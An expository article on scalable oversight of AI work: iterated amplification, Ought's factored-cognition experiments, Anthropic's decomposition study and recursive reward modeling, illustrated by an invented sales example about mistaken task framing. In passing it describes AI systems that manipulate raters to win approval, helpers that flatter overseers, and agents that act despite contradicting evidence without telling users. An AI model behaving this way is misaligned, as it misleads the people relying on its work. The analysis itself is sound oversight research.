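# Root-framing errors that survive decomposition-based oversight of AI work

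## How a mistaken starting point survives step-by-step checks

Decomposition-based oversight is a way of supervising AI work that is too large for one person to judge at once. The supervisor splits the work, or its evaluation, into parts small enough to judge, and relies on those judgements when accepting the whole. If the original task statement is wrong, every part can pass its check while the finished work fails to do what anyone wanted.

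Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, gave an early argument for splitting work this way. Some tasks, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, are "beyond human scale". One person can't do them or take in enough of the evidence to judge an attempt. In their proposed method, Iterated Amplification, a person breaks a question into subquestions, gives these to copies of an AI system, and composes an answer from the subanswers. In the experiments, a hand-written algorithm split toy problems, such as finding distances in a graph. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments don't show whether people can split messy real tasks.

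The motive for decomposition has become more pressing as AI agents take on research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe research tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One remedy they consider is to split such a task into easier subtasks, have people judge those, and use those judgements to assess the whole. They doubt that existing methods are good enough, partly because some subtasks will still be hard to judge.

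Splitting a task also lets workers do their parts without understanding most of it. In the standard example, which *Task Decomposition* uses, a team summarizes a book paragraph by paragraph, then page by page, then chapter by chapter, and nobody working on a paragraph has to understand the book. *AGISF Week 4*, a set of course notes on scalable oversight, warns that summaries built this way may miss the high-level plot.

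Decomposition still brings real gains. *SheetMind* (2025) reports that splitting spreadsheet instructions into subtasks with a manager agent lowered the rate of silently wrong workbooks by 8.1 percentage points over 221 tasks. Some failures became visible because a subtask that never finishes is easier to notice than a plausible file with a wrong number. When the steps are tiny, correcting errors at each one can let a system complete a million of them, as in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025).

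### The root and an invented example

The root is the top-level statement of a task, from which all subtasks derive. It consists of the task's question, assumptions, requirements and measure of success. A local check tests one subtask's result against that subtask's instructions. A root review is any check that compares the root with the intended purpose or with evidence about the world. A root-framing error is a mistake in the root, so work that satisfies the root as written does not do what someone intended.

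In a team of AI agents, the root is usually a brief, the task description an agent receives from a person or another agent. The orchestrator is the agent that divides the task and hands out the parts. The scaffold is the program around the language model that plans, calls tools, passes messages between agents and runs checks.

In an invented example, a manager reads in the monthly figures that sales were 10,000 units in February and 8,000 in March. She asks a team of agents to explain why sales fell and to account for all 2,000 missing units. The orchestrator assigns one worker to break down the fall by region, one by product and one by campaign. The region worker finds that the North went from 6,000 units to 4,700 and the South from 4,000 to 3,300. Another agent recomputes the figures and gets the same results. The two drops, 1,300 and 700, add up to 2,000. The product and campaign figures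 add up as well. The team's final report puts 65 percent of the fall in the North and recommends more advertising there.

Sales were 10,000 units in both February and March. The reported total fell in March because the finance department began deducting returned goods that month, and customers returned 2,000 units. The apparent decline in the North is the number of units that customers there returned.

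Counting both months by the same rule, before returns, exposes the mistake because the difference is zero. No subtask includes that comparison, because the orchestrator wrote every subtask on the premise that there was a fall to divide up. Recomputing the figures a third time would not help, and neither would splitting them further by week or by shop, which would only produce more correct numbers about returns, labeled as lost sales.

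### What the local checks prove

Let G be the intended goal and G′ the goal as written. The orchestrator derives instructions s₁, …, sₙ from G′, and the workers produce results y₁, …, yₙ. The argument for accepting the combined output y then runs:

1. Each result yᵢ satisfies its instructions sᵢ. (The local checks establish this.)
2. If every yᵢ satisfies sᵢ, then y satisfies G′. (The split covers the task, and the combination is correct.)
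3. Therefore y satisfies G′.

The argument is valid, but G does not appear in it. To conclude that the output satisfies G, the supervisor also needs the premise that, in the actual world, any output satisfying G′ also satisfies G. In the sales case, G is to learn what happened to sales, and the missing premise, that the February and March totals count the same thing, is false.

If the bridging premise is false, y may still satisfy G by luck, but the supervisor loses her reason to believe that it does. Suppose she gives the premise a probability of 0.9. Perfect local checks can then raise her confidence that y satisfies G to 0.9, but adding more checks cannot raise it further, ignoring lucky successes. The probability in practice has to be measured, and researchers have counted errors of this kind in the output of Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia and in failed runs of agent teams.

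Software engineers worked on this gap long before there were AI agents. Zave recalls that she and Michael Jackson felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood what requirements were, which led to their 1997 paper on the foundations of the subject. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, sets out the resulting form of argument:

{SPEC, ASM, DOM} ⊨ Req

The world meets the requirements (Req) if the machine meets its specifications (SPEC), the assumptions about the world (ASM) and the general properties of the domain (DOM) hold, and all of these are consistent. SPEC corresponds to G′ and Req to G, and ASM and DOM connect the two. Engineers chain such arguments into trees, much as an orchestrator does with subtasks, and van Lamsweerde warns that wrong assumptions can cause fatal errors even when the derivations are correct.

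Both he and Easterbrook, in *What are requirements?* (2004), discuss a case where "fatal" is literal. An aircraft should enable reverse thrust only while it is moving on the runway. The control software cannot sense that directly, so engineers specified that it should enable reverse thrust if and only if the wheel sensors pulse. This works provided that the wheels turn when, and only when, the aircraft is moving on the runway. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer did not register the landing, so the pilot could not engage reverse thrust. The plane overran the runway and caught fire, and two people died. Easterbrook counts this failure as a major factor among several. Software that behaves like this can pass every test against its specification.

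Easterbrook uses the engineering terms verification, for checking whether a solution solves the stated problem, and validation, for checking whether the stated problem matches the real one. Local checks, together with a check of the combination, are verification, while root review is validation. He holds that validation is always subjective, since people can disagree about what is true of the world. That seems too strong for the sales case, where anyone can settle the matter by looking up the accounting rule. It fits better where the doubt is about what somebody wanted. The division can be very sharp in mathematics, where G′ may be a theorem written in a formal language such as Lean. A computer can then check a proof of the theorem, but this doesn't establish whether the theorem is the one the mathematician had in mind.

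### Four kinds of root-framing error

The root of a decomposition can be the wrong question. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every number that occurs twice and return 1, 3, 4. A team that adopts one reading can build and test the program flawlessly even though the user meant the other.

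A false assumption is an untrue claim about the world that the root takes for granted, such as the supposed fall in sales. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests another, in which a user tells an agent to delete a folder because it is empty, but the folder's record shows one item.

Another error is a missing requirement, a condition that the result must meet but nobody wrote down. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required the result to contain only elements found in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the specification did not require the result to contain *all* the shared elements.

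The last kind is a wrong measure of success. Christiano and colleagues give the example of using user-reported satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. A system trained to maximize the ratings may learn to manipulate the people who give them. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to spread once research agents devise their own metrics, because a flaw in a metric carries over into all later work that optimizes for that metric.

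The categories overlap. The sales case could be classified as a wrong measure, because a total after returns measures demand poorly. The classification is still useful because it suggests where to look for the error. Evidence about the world can expose a false assumption, but a reviewer may discover a wrong question only by asking the person who posed it.

### Errors below the root

Three other errors can look the same from outside, and they need different repairs.

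In a bad split, the root is right but the subtasks don't fully cover it. If sales had really fallen, a split by region that left out online orders would be a bad split. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) gives a more natural example, in which an agent reviewing software subscriptions converts every contract to a monthly cost. This makes the contracts easier to compare but hides that an annual one renews automatically next week, which is the deadline the task is about. *OrchestraBench* (2026) scores splits by comparing them with a reference split of the same arithmetic problem, so the score doesn't test whether that problem is the right one to solve.

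A wrong subtask result is an ordinary mistake within one part, such as a wrong total for the South. Local checks exist to catch these mistakes, and they matter a good deal because uncaught mistakes can spread. In *OrchestraBench*, silent errors of meaning spread further in longer chains of steps, with the average measure of spread rising from 0.93 at three steps to 4.67 at seven, while tool faults did not spread at all. A root-framing error is also silent, and it comes before every step.

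A faulty combination produces a wrong whole from correct parts. For example, someone who added the regional drop to the product drop would wrongly report a fall of 4,000 units. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give some evidence that a new AI system is safe. If all ten rely on the same assumption, a reader who counts them as independent will be far too confident. The proposal in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) depends on combining the parts correctly, since it relies on the hypothesis that if the subtask solutions are aligned, the complete solution will be too.

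Existing tools for tracing failures tend to cover only these lower levels. *Meta-Agent* (2026), for instance, sorts failures into local ones within an agent, upstream ones inherited from earlier agents, and structural ones caused by a flawed decomposition. None of these categories includes failures in which the task itself was mistaken but was decomposed correctly.

### Could a worker notice and object?

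A worker can catch a mistaken starting point. For example, the agent computing the northern figures might notice that March is net of returns and say so. But this requires the worker to see the starting point, see evidence against it, and have a channel through which an objection can change it.

Many designs deliberately withhold the overall task from workers. *AGISF Week 4* describes the field's central hypothesis as concerning whether people can solve hard problems by combining contributions from workers "who don't know the big picture". A worker asked only to compute northern sales for two months has no reason to think that a change in the counting rule matters. Some scaffolds do better. *OneDayAgent* (2026), for example, keeps the user's original request as the overall intent that each subtask must serve. This helps prevent drift from the request, but if the request itself contains the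 mistake, every worker receives that mistake as part of the intent to serve.

Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can look up is the same in two situations, the agent is equally likely in both to act before asking a question. In the sales case, a worker who can open only the two monthly totals cannot tell a real fall from a change in the counting rule. The researchers also ran an experiment in which users asked agents to do things such as cancel a named customer's flight reservation, and varied what the search tool returned. With one matching record, 36 earlier agents went ahead in 80 percent of runs. With two matches, they went ahead in 79 percent of runs when the tool showed only the first, 54 percent when it also gave a count of two, and 20 percent when it listed both records. The newest Claude and GPT models used this evidence much better and never went ahead after a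 count or a listing, but they still went ahead in 93 to 100 percent of runs when the tool showed the first match and gave no hint of another.

The results for the folder requests are more encouraging. Among 27 agents that reliably acted when the user's claim that the folder was empty was true, the rate of acting fell to 28 percent when a count in the record contradicted the claim. With the same record and no claim from the user, the rate was 67 percent. Agents often check a false assumption when it is stated openly next to a record that refutes it. But these were single agents with the record in front of them, and a worker three briefs away from the manager is in a harder position. Agents can also fail to use evidence that is available to them. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) lists, among recurring failures, agents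 that accept a user's loose description of a device when a diagnostic tool could check it.

Even if the northern worker spots the returns, it may have no way to report them if the orchestrator asked only for two numbers. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds 300 recorded runs in which agents had a relevant result and ignored it, left it out of the discussion or did not share it with the agents who needed it. An agent that can tell the user about a doubt may still not do so. When Zhao and colleagues made the action reversible, so that an agent could act first and mention the doubt afterwards, 11 of the 12 earlier agents that acted despite a count of two told the user in at most half of those runs.

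The objection also has to reach someone who can rewrite the root. An orchestrator that cannot go back to the manager can do little more than add "after returns" to a table and keep explaining the fall. Lahiri argues that, in software, only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right. He describes a system, TiCoder, that finds inputs on which candidate programs disagree and asks the user which output is correct. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they correctly judged rose from 40 to 84 percent with TiCoder.

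## Factored cognition: separate workers answering separate questions

Factored cognition is the idea that people can do hard thinking by splitting it into small pieces and giving each piece to someone who knows little about the rest. Ought, a non-profit research organization, studied it in its main project in 2018. Andreas Stuhlmüller's talk *Factored Cognition* (2018) describes the project's design. Each question has a workspace, where one person works on it for a short time, such as 15 minutes, and can answer it, write notes or ask subquestions. Each subquestion opens a new workspace for a different person, who can ask further subquestions. This produces a tree with the original question at the top, and a budget limits its size.

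Workers learn about the rest of the tree only through the question they receive and the answers to their own subquestions. Ought wanted this isolation because it hoped to train AI systems on records of what the workers did. If nobody works long enough to build up unrecorded knowledge, the record contains all the information each worker had. Stuhlmüller thought people could trust such a system more easily because a bad outcome would have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed, though he called this "far from a guarantee". A mistaken root question can lead to a bad outcome even when everyone endorses each step.

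Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses the example of multiplying 351 by 5019. The person at the top might ask one worker for 300 × 5019 and another for 51 × 5019. She adds their answers, 1,505,700 and 255,969, and gets 1,761,669. Suppose she misread her notes and the first number should have been 315. Both workers' answers and the addition are still correct. The worker on 300 × 5019 couldn't have noticed the mistake, because that worker would have been asked the same question if the number had been right.

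Some workers see even less than that, because Ought uses pointers, which are references that a worker can pass on without opening. Pointers let people handle material that is too long to read, such as a book. A worker might receive the question "What is #1 times #2?" and plan the multiplication without looking at either number.

### HCH and iterated amplification

HCH is an idealized version of this tree with no limit on its size. The name stands for "Humans Consulting HCH" and comes from Paul Christiano, whose work Ought was building on. Imagine a person, H, who can consult a machine, and suppose that the machine answers every question exactly as H would if she could consult the machine. She is then consulting copies of herself, who can consult further copies. One can build this up a level at a time:

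HCH₀(Q) = H's answer to Q on her own

HCHₙ₊₁(Q) = H's answer to Q when she can put subquestions to HCHₙ

HCH is the limit as n grows. Even small versions would take far too much work to run with real people. If everyone asks ten subquestions, a tree with five levels below the top needs 111,111 people. At 15 minutes each, that is almost 28,000 hours of work for one answer. Each extra level adds helpers, but Q remains the question as written, and the definition doesn't refer to what the asker meant by it.

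Christiano and colleagues designed iterated amplification to get the tree's answers without running the tree. They train a model, X, which starts out answering at random. H answers a sample of questions with copies of X as helpers, and a second model learns to imitate how she chooses subquestions and combines the subanswers. This second model then answers many more questions, also with the help of copies of X, and X trains on those questions and answers. At first X can learn only the simple answers that H could give alone. Once X can give those answers, H can use copies of it to answer slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H.

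On five toy problems, with an algorithm in the role of H, X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. X needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of solved problems.

X got no correct answers from outside, apart from simple facts that the algorithm could look up. Christiano and colleagues explain that the objective is implicit in how the person coordinates the copies. This makes the method attractive, but it also means that the training process has nothing to check the question itself against. One of their examples is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. H asks about usefulness, cost and risks, and further down the tree somebody estimates interest rates on the debt. If the city would do better to run its existing buses more often, the tree will still carefully compare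 the two designs, and whoever is estimating interest rates has no reason to bring up buses.

Training also discards the tree of subquestions and answers. X is trained only on the top question and the final answer, so if a helper raised a doubt and H left it out of her answer, the doubt never reaches X.

### What a worker deep in the tree can see

Suppose the manager from the sales example uses such a tree to find out why sales fell. One level down, a worker receives the question "How much of the fall came from the North?" and can see from it that somebody believes sales fell. Another level down, a different worker receives "How many units did the North sell in March?" She looks up the figure and returns it, without knowing that anyone believes sales fell or will compare her figure with February's.

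Ought recognized this weakness from the start. Its taxonomy states that if the person at the top makes a mistake, the overall answer will be wrong. It also describes failures in which every worker acts sensibly given what she can see, but nobody notices the problem because nobody sees the whole.

One remedy the taxonomy proposes is a "reflect" command, which would turn the whole tree into an object that workers can inspect, including the questions above their own. A worker could then read those questions to find out why someone needed the March figure. Ought also considered keeping every workspace open after it had produced an answer, so that later workers could improve the answer. If someone rewrote a subquestion, the system would mark the work below it as out of date.

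But the people who inspect the tree would also work on small pieces of it. Ought worried that this might be circular, because a group that could reason well about a huge tree in small steps would already have solved the problem the inspection was meant to fix.

In the basic design, the tree receives one fully specified question and its only contact with the outside world is the final answer, so workers cannot ask the user anything. Ought sketched an extension in which workers could talk with the user. Only one worker at a time would hold the pointer to the user, and she would lose it when she passed it on, because simultaneous conversations would interfere with each other. The worker with the March figure could ask the manager about it only if everyone above her had handed the pointer down.

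### Ought's experiments with people

Ought first tested whether people could work this way. In November and December 2018 it ran seven one-hour sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants, on a web application called Mosaic. In most sessions the participants answered SAT reading questions, with 90 seconds for each workspace. They finished only a few of the problems (Ought, 2018). A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split. Ought thought the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, and concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also decided that the time limits had made people frantic, and that limiting how much they could read and write would be a better way to keep the pieces small.

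In a second experiment, Relay, people worked in sequence instead of in a tree. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes how 103 programmers attempted 40 puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. Each player had ten minutes with the shared notes and code before a new player took over. The players solved four puzzles in 48 hours of total work. Goldhaber and Evans conclude that relay work by inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone, but they didn't compare the two rigorously and couldn't say how much of the failure came from the choice of puzzles, the players or the software.

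Relay players, unlike the workers in a tree, could read the original puzzle and everything their predecessors had written. Even so, in the longest chain, which had 41 players, a one-line bug stayed in the code until the last player. The bug was an error in one step rather than in the root, but it shows that a worker may have access to a mistake and still lack the time to find it. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents and sometimes spending the full ten minutes reading. He made the most progress when the notes contained a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which he could do without understanding the whole puzzle. This helps productivity, but a player who works without understanding the puzzle can't tell whether the group has misunderstood it.

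In March 2019 Ought switched from splitting up the work to splitting up its evaluation. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which a judge had to decide which of two experts was honest about what a music album's reviewer thought, and which was trying to mislead her. Both experts could read the whole review, but she could read at most 650 characters. She could ask up to six questions, and each went to a new judge, who also had to choose between two expert answers. The experts couldn't invent quotations. Ought reported that it hadn't yet shown the method to work reliably. One tree of questions ran for more than two months and involved 22 participants without producing a final answer.

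### Judging an argument one step at a time

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports the most informative of these experiments for errors at the top of a decomposition. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine it. Each judge saw only one step. Some saw the main claim with the subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if the subclaims were true, while others saw one subclaim with its quotations. The system accepted a main claim only if every step passed.

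There were 49 such arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and the judges made 2,722 judgments. When the judges saw only the main claim, they did no better than chance. With subclaims and the best settings for combining the judges' scores, the system accepted ten of the true claims and only one of the false ones. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and the results depended heavily on them. With the settings Ought used to study the mistakes, the system accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones.

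In eight of those nine cases, the judges didn't notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the reviewer emphasized the film's political statements and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading. Together these look convincing, but the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert could reply only with quotations from the review, so couldn't point out that the evidence was missing. Ought suggested letting critics write their own objections, but hadn't tried this.

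The judges at the top of each argument could see the main claim and reject it by giving it a low score, but they lacked clear evidence against it. The experiment doesn't measure root-framing errors, because Ought wanted to know whether the claim was true and gave the tree that question. The SAT and Project Euler questions were also the right ones for their purposes. Ought's results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about the drawbacks of isolating workers, but very little about how often workers in a tree would notice that they had been given the wrong question.

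The evidence is also limited because Ought's own employees wrote the claims and arguments, knowing what the experiment was for, and because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Ought still concluded that judges who see one step each can tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, and it expected larger trees to do better.

### Anthropic's test of fresh contexts

By 2023 researchers could use language models as the workers. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) compared three ways of getting a model to reason before it answers. One of its example questions is whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore.

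In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning step by step and then answers. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions, such as when each band formed, and answers them as it goes, all in the same context as the original question and everything around it. In factored decomposition, the model also writes subquestions, but each goes to a fresh context containing only the subquestion and standard instructions and examples. The model then receives the subanswers and either asks more subquestions or gives its final answer.

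The study mainly tested whether the written reasoning reflects how the model really reaches its answer. One test added a line in which the user suggests a wrong answer but is curious to hear the model's view. If the model switches to the suggested answer and its reasoning never mentions the suggestion, the reasoning is not the full explanation. In another test, the researchers planted a mistake in the reasoning and counted how often the final answer changed. The model, fine-tuned from the same base as Claude 1.3, answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections.

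| Method | Accuracy | Change when the user suggests a wrong answer | Answers that change after a planted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | −21.3 points | 9.6% |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | −29.1 points | 28.7% |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | −9.2 points | 33.6% |

When the model split the question but answered the subquestions in the same context, the user's suggestion lowered its accuracy more than it did with ordinary chain of thought. Answering each subquestion in a fresh context, where the model couldn't see the suggestion, reduced the loss to 9.2 points. Some loss probably remained because the model still read the original prompt when it chose the subquestions and gave the final answer.

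Another kind of bias had much less effect. Radhakrishnan and colleagues arranged the examples in the prompt so that the correct choice was always A. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points with chain of thought and by 2.8 with chain-of-thought decomposition. It rose by 2.1 with factored decomposition, an increase the researchers attributed to noise.

The planted mistakes show that the final answer depends more on the written steps when the model decomposes the question. That helps anyone checking the reasoning, but it also means a wrong step does more damage.

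These numbers come from one 2023 model answering short factual questions, so they don't measure the benefit for a model from 2025 or 2026. The mechanism should carry over, since a model can't defer to a suggestion it never receives, but fresh contexts help less if the model rarely defers to wrong suggestions.

### Why fresh contexts help with one framing and hide another

Radhakrishnan and colleagues argue that fresh contexts reduce the influence of a bias as long as the subquestions don't carry it. A suggested answer is easy to leave out because it is separate from the question. For example, someone can ask when The Shins formed without repeating the user's suggestion.

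A mistaken assumption is often part of the question. Suppose the manager writes, "I think the North is to blame, but I'm curious what you find. Why did sales fall by 2,000 units?" Fresh contexts will keep her guess about the North away from the worker who looks up sales in the South, but not her belief that sales fell. That belief reaches some workers as a phrase like "the fall" and others only as a choice of which numbers to look up, so it no longer looks like something that somebody might dispute.

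Isolation can also remove the evidence against the assumption. If the manager had attached a note from the finance department about returned goods, a model answering in a single context could have read it. A worker in a fresh context gets the note only if the orchestrator selects it as relevant, and an orchestrator that did so would probably have questioned the fall already. Missing context may also explain some of the lower accuracy of factored decomposition. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without more context.

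So a supervisor has to decide what to withhold from workers. Here, the workers are better off seeing the manager's purpose and the finance note but not her guess. That choice is easy in this example, but the orchestrator has to make it before it knows which parts of the prompt are wrong.

### Could the tree correct its own question?

Alignment researchers have argued online about whether HCH could recover from a badly stated question. One critic compared it to a bureaucracy. If the person at the top fails to convey what she wants to the people one level down, he argued, no one below her can correct the error, because only she knows what she wanted. He added that putting a problem into words already replaces it with an approximation. He pointed to software companies, where staff often build the wrong thing even though a manager can explain the whole problem to them in detail, without splitting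 it.

The critic argued that she would only move the difficulty by asking her helpers which questions to ask, because they would need to know what belongs on the list, and so would their helpers. If the list lacks an important question and nobody knows the question is important, watching the tree at work won't reveal that anything is missing.

A defender of HCH replied that, rather than split a hard question straight away, a sensible person would pass it unaltered to many teams, who would try different approaches and criticize each other's work. At every step, workers could ask whether the question was ambiguous and follow pointers back to the people who had asked it. He thought such a tree could devote nearly all its effort to avoiding mistakes. If it couldn't answer a question, he saw no strong reason to expect it to return a confident wrong answer rather than an admission of its limits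 and advice on how to proceed. He agreed that H would have to be capable and careful, and he was less sure about iterated amplification, which doesn't have the resources for such elaborate arrangements.

Neither of them had an experiment to settle it, but for each version of the tree, it helps to ask whether workers can see the root, find evidence against it, and get an objection heard.

The critic is right about the basic tree, where most workers can't see the original question. The defender's version shows it to them. But teams that receive the whole question unaltered are no longer working in isolation, and they also receive any misleading suggestion that came with it. They would also need enough time to use what they can see, which the Relay players often didn't have.

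Whether the workers would see evidence against the root depends on the kind of error. A team with the manager's full question and access to the accounts could discover the new rule about returns, much as the agents that Zhao and colleagues tested often held back when a record contradicted the user. The critic's claim that no one lower down can correct an error at the top is therefore too strong for a false assumption like this one. It is much more convincing when the manager has asked the wrong question, because then the evidence of what she meant is in her head. Copies of her might guess her meaning better than ordinary employees would, since they'd share her habits of speech. But they would also share her blind spots, so if she has never heard that finance changes its rules, they may not think to check.

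Questions about method don't automatically reach the root either. Stuhlmüller considered them perhaps the most important use of the tree. His pattern is to ask "What approach should we take to problem #1?" and then follow the recommendation. This can greatly improve the approach, but it leaves problem #1 unchanged. A worker might recommend checking the monthly totals before explaining the difference, which would be enough in the sales case, but it would be safer to ask outright what could be wrong with the question. For the game about music reviews, Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, similarly suggested that the judge always begin by asking the experts which procedure to use. Ought found this strategy, like the others it had seen, promising but not sufficient on its own.

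A worker in any of these trees can object by putting her doubt into her answer, but that doubt may not be addressed further up. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that when the model in the Anthropic study got no usable answer to a subquestion, it sometimes asked the same subquestion again instead of correcting it. In the toy problems of Christiano and colleagues, the tree could refuse to answer, because the algorithm returned a question mark whenever the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. But that signal depends on something not fitting together, so it would not appear for the regional sales figures, which are consistent with each other.

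If the doubt reaches the top of HCH, H can rewrite the question, provided it was hers. A model trained by iterated amplification will answer other people's questions, which it can't rewrite. The best it can do is reply that sales may not have fallen and ask whether finance has changed how it counts them. It will have learned to do that only if H answered doubtful questions the same way during training.

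## Recursive reward modeling: AI help in judging an answer

Iterated amplification splits a question among many helpers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modeling, in which a single agent does the task and other AI systems help a person judge the result. This looks better suited to catching root-framing errors, because the person who wanted the work also judges it. She may notice that a finished report isn't what she needed, even if every instruction behind it seemed sensible at the time. But the method is for work that she can't judge alone, so a lot depends on what her helpers point out.

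### How one agent helps to judge the next

In ordinary reward modeling, a person scores an agent's results or picks the better of two, and a separate model, the reward model, learns to predict her judgments. The agent then learns by trial and error to produce results that the reward model scores highly. Nobody has to write the goal down, which helps when people can recognize a good result but can't define one. The reward model in effect replaces the written goal, G′, and like a written goal, it can differ from the intended goal, G.

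Leike and colleagues assume that a model can learn what people intend accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. They admit that the second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where recognizing the right answer can be as hard as finding it. It holds again if the person also asks for an explanation, since checking an explanation is usually easier than coming up with one.

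Some results are too hard for anyone to judge unaided. Leike and colleagues mention machine code and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects take a long time to appear. For such cases they propose a chain of agents. A person first trains an agent, A₁, on a narrow task that she can judge alone, and she chooses a task that will help her judge something harder. She then trains A₂ by judging its results with A₁'s help. In general, Aₖ₋₁ helps her judge the results of Aₖ.

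One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so helpers summarize the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. Another is an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. A helper checks whether the agent did the experiments correctly, and whether the paper is clear, novel, interesting and true to the results. Judging whether the paper is interesting comes closest to a root review, and is probably also where a helper is least reliable.

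The evaluation has to cover every aspect of the result that matters. Leike and colleagues warn that the new agent may push any aspect nobody assesses in an arbitrary direction. Suppose the user wanted a novel for ten-year-olds and no helper reports on whether the book suits them. The writing agent could then get excellent marks for plot, grammar, characters and prose with a book that no ten-year-old should read. Here the requirement is missing from the evaluation rather than from the instructions. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of aspects to assess and another name what the list leaves out. They also suggest learning from real-world outcomes, which is slower but depends less on anyone having thought of the right aspect beforehand.

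As the chain grows, the person does a smaller share of the judging and gives coarser feedback. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes early in the chain grow into larger ones later. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of a helper that tends to tell people what they want to hear. Such a helper then helps train a worse agent at the next level. That tendency would particularly damage a root review. If A₁ has learned to agree with the sales manager, it won't tell her that sales never fell. She will then reward A₂ for explaining the fall, and A₂ will help her judge A₃.

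### A plan and its largest weakness

Recursive reward modeling is easily confused with factored cognition, which splits the task itself. In an online discussion, one reader asked how recursive reward modeling applied to splitting 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 into smaller sums. The reply was that it didn't, because it splits the evaluation and leaves the task whole. In the example given, one agent proposes a plan and another names the largest weakness it can find in the plan. The human decides whether this really is a weakness and how serious it is, and judges the plan on that basis.

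Let φ(x) mean that the human approves plan x without help. Ordinary reward modeling then looks for a plan that makes this true:

∃x φ(x)

With a critic, let φ(x, y) mean that the human still approves x after considering objection y. The planner wins if φ(x, y) is true, and the critic wins if it is false. A plan that deserves approval should survive every objection, so the problem becomes:

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

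In words, there is a plan x such that, for every objection y, the human still approves x. Each further level of help adds another quantifier, alternating between "there is" and "for every". Leike and colleagues point out that mathematicians can write nearly every formal statement they care about in this way, which suggests that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. But the analogy is loose, because a real critic may miss the best objection.

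The formula doesn't restrict y to mistakes inside the plan. In the sales example, x is the report that attributes the fall in sales to the North and recommends more advertising there. The critic could reply that the March total is net of returns and that sales didn't fall. The manager could confirm this with one call to finance. Because the critic sees the whole report and its purpose, it can find a mistake in the root that the worker with the March figure had no reason to look for.

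The manager still has to recognize the objection as valid, and whether she does depends on the standard behind φ. If she judges the report by her original request, which was to account for all 2,000 missing units, the objection can look like an excuse for not answering. Since the report does account for them, she approves it, φ(x, y) is true, and the critic loses despite raising the best objection available. If she judges the report by what she wanted to know, she rejects it because of the same objection.

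Her habits would also shape the critic, because it is rewarded when she accepts an objection. If she tends to dismiss doubts about her premises, the critic will learn to point out rounding errors instead, and if she accepts such doubts too readily, it will learn to challenge sound premises. Both problems are manageable when she can look the premise up, as with an accounting rule. They are much worse when the premise is a claim such as that a certain protein causes a disease, because judging y may then take as much expertise as judging x.

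### OpenAI's book summaries

In 2021, OpenAI tried a related method on a real task, training GPT-3, now a very old model, to summarize novels (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). A person needed more than 12 hours on average to read one of the books and another hour to write a summary. GPT-3 couldn't process a whole book at once because its input was limited to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words).

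A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages. GPT-3 summarized each passage, then combined those summaries, 10 to 13 at a time, into summaries of longer stretches. It repeated the combining step until it had one summary of the book, usually after three rounds. For context, the researchers also gave it as many of the preceding summaries as would fit.

Human labelers wrote sample summaries and compared pairs of summaries written by the model. A reward model learned from these comparisons, and its scores were used to train GPT-3. Each summary was a separate task, and no reward passed between levels. The reward for a summary of chapter three therefore did not depend on its effect on the summary of the book.

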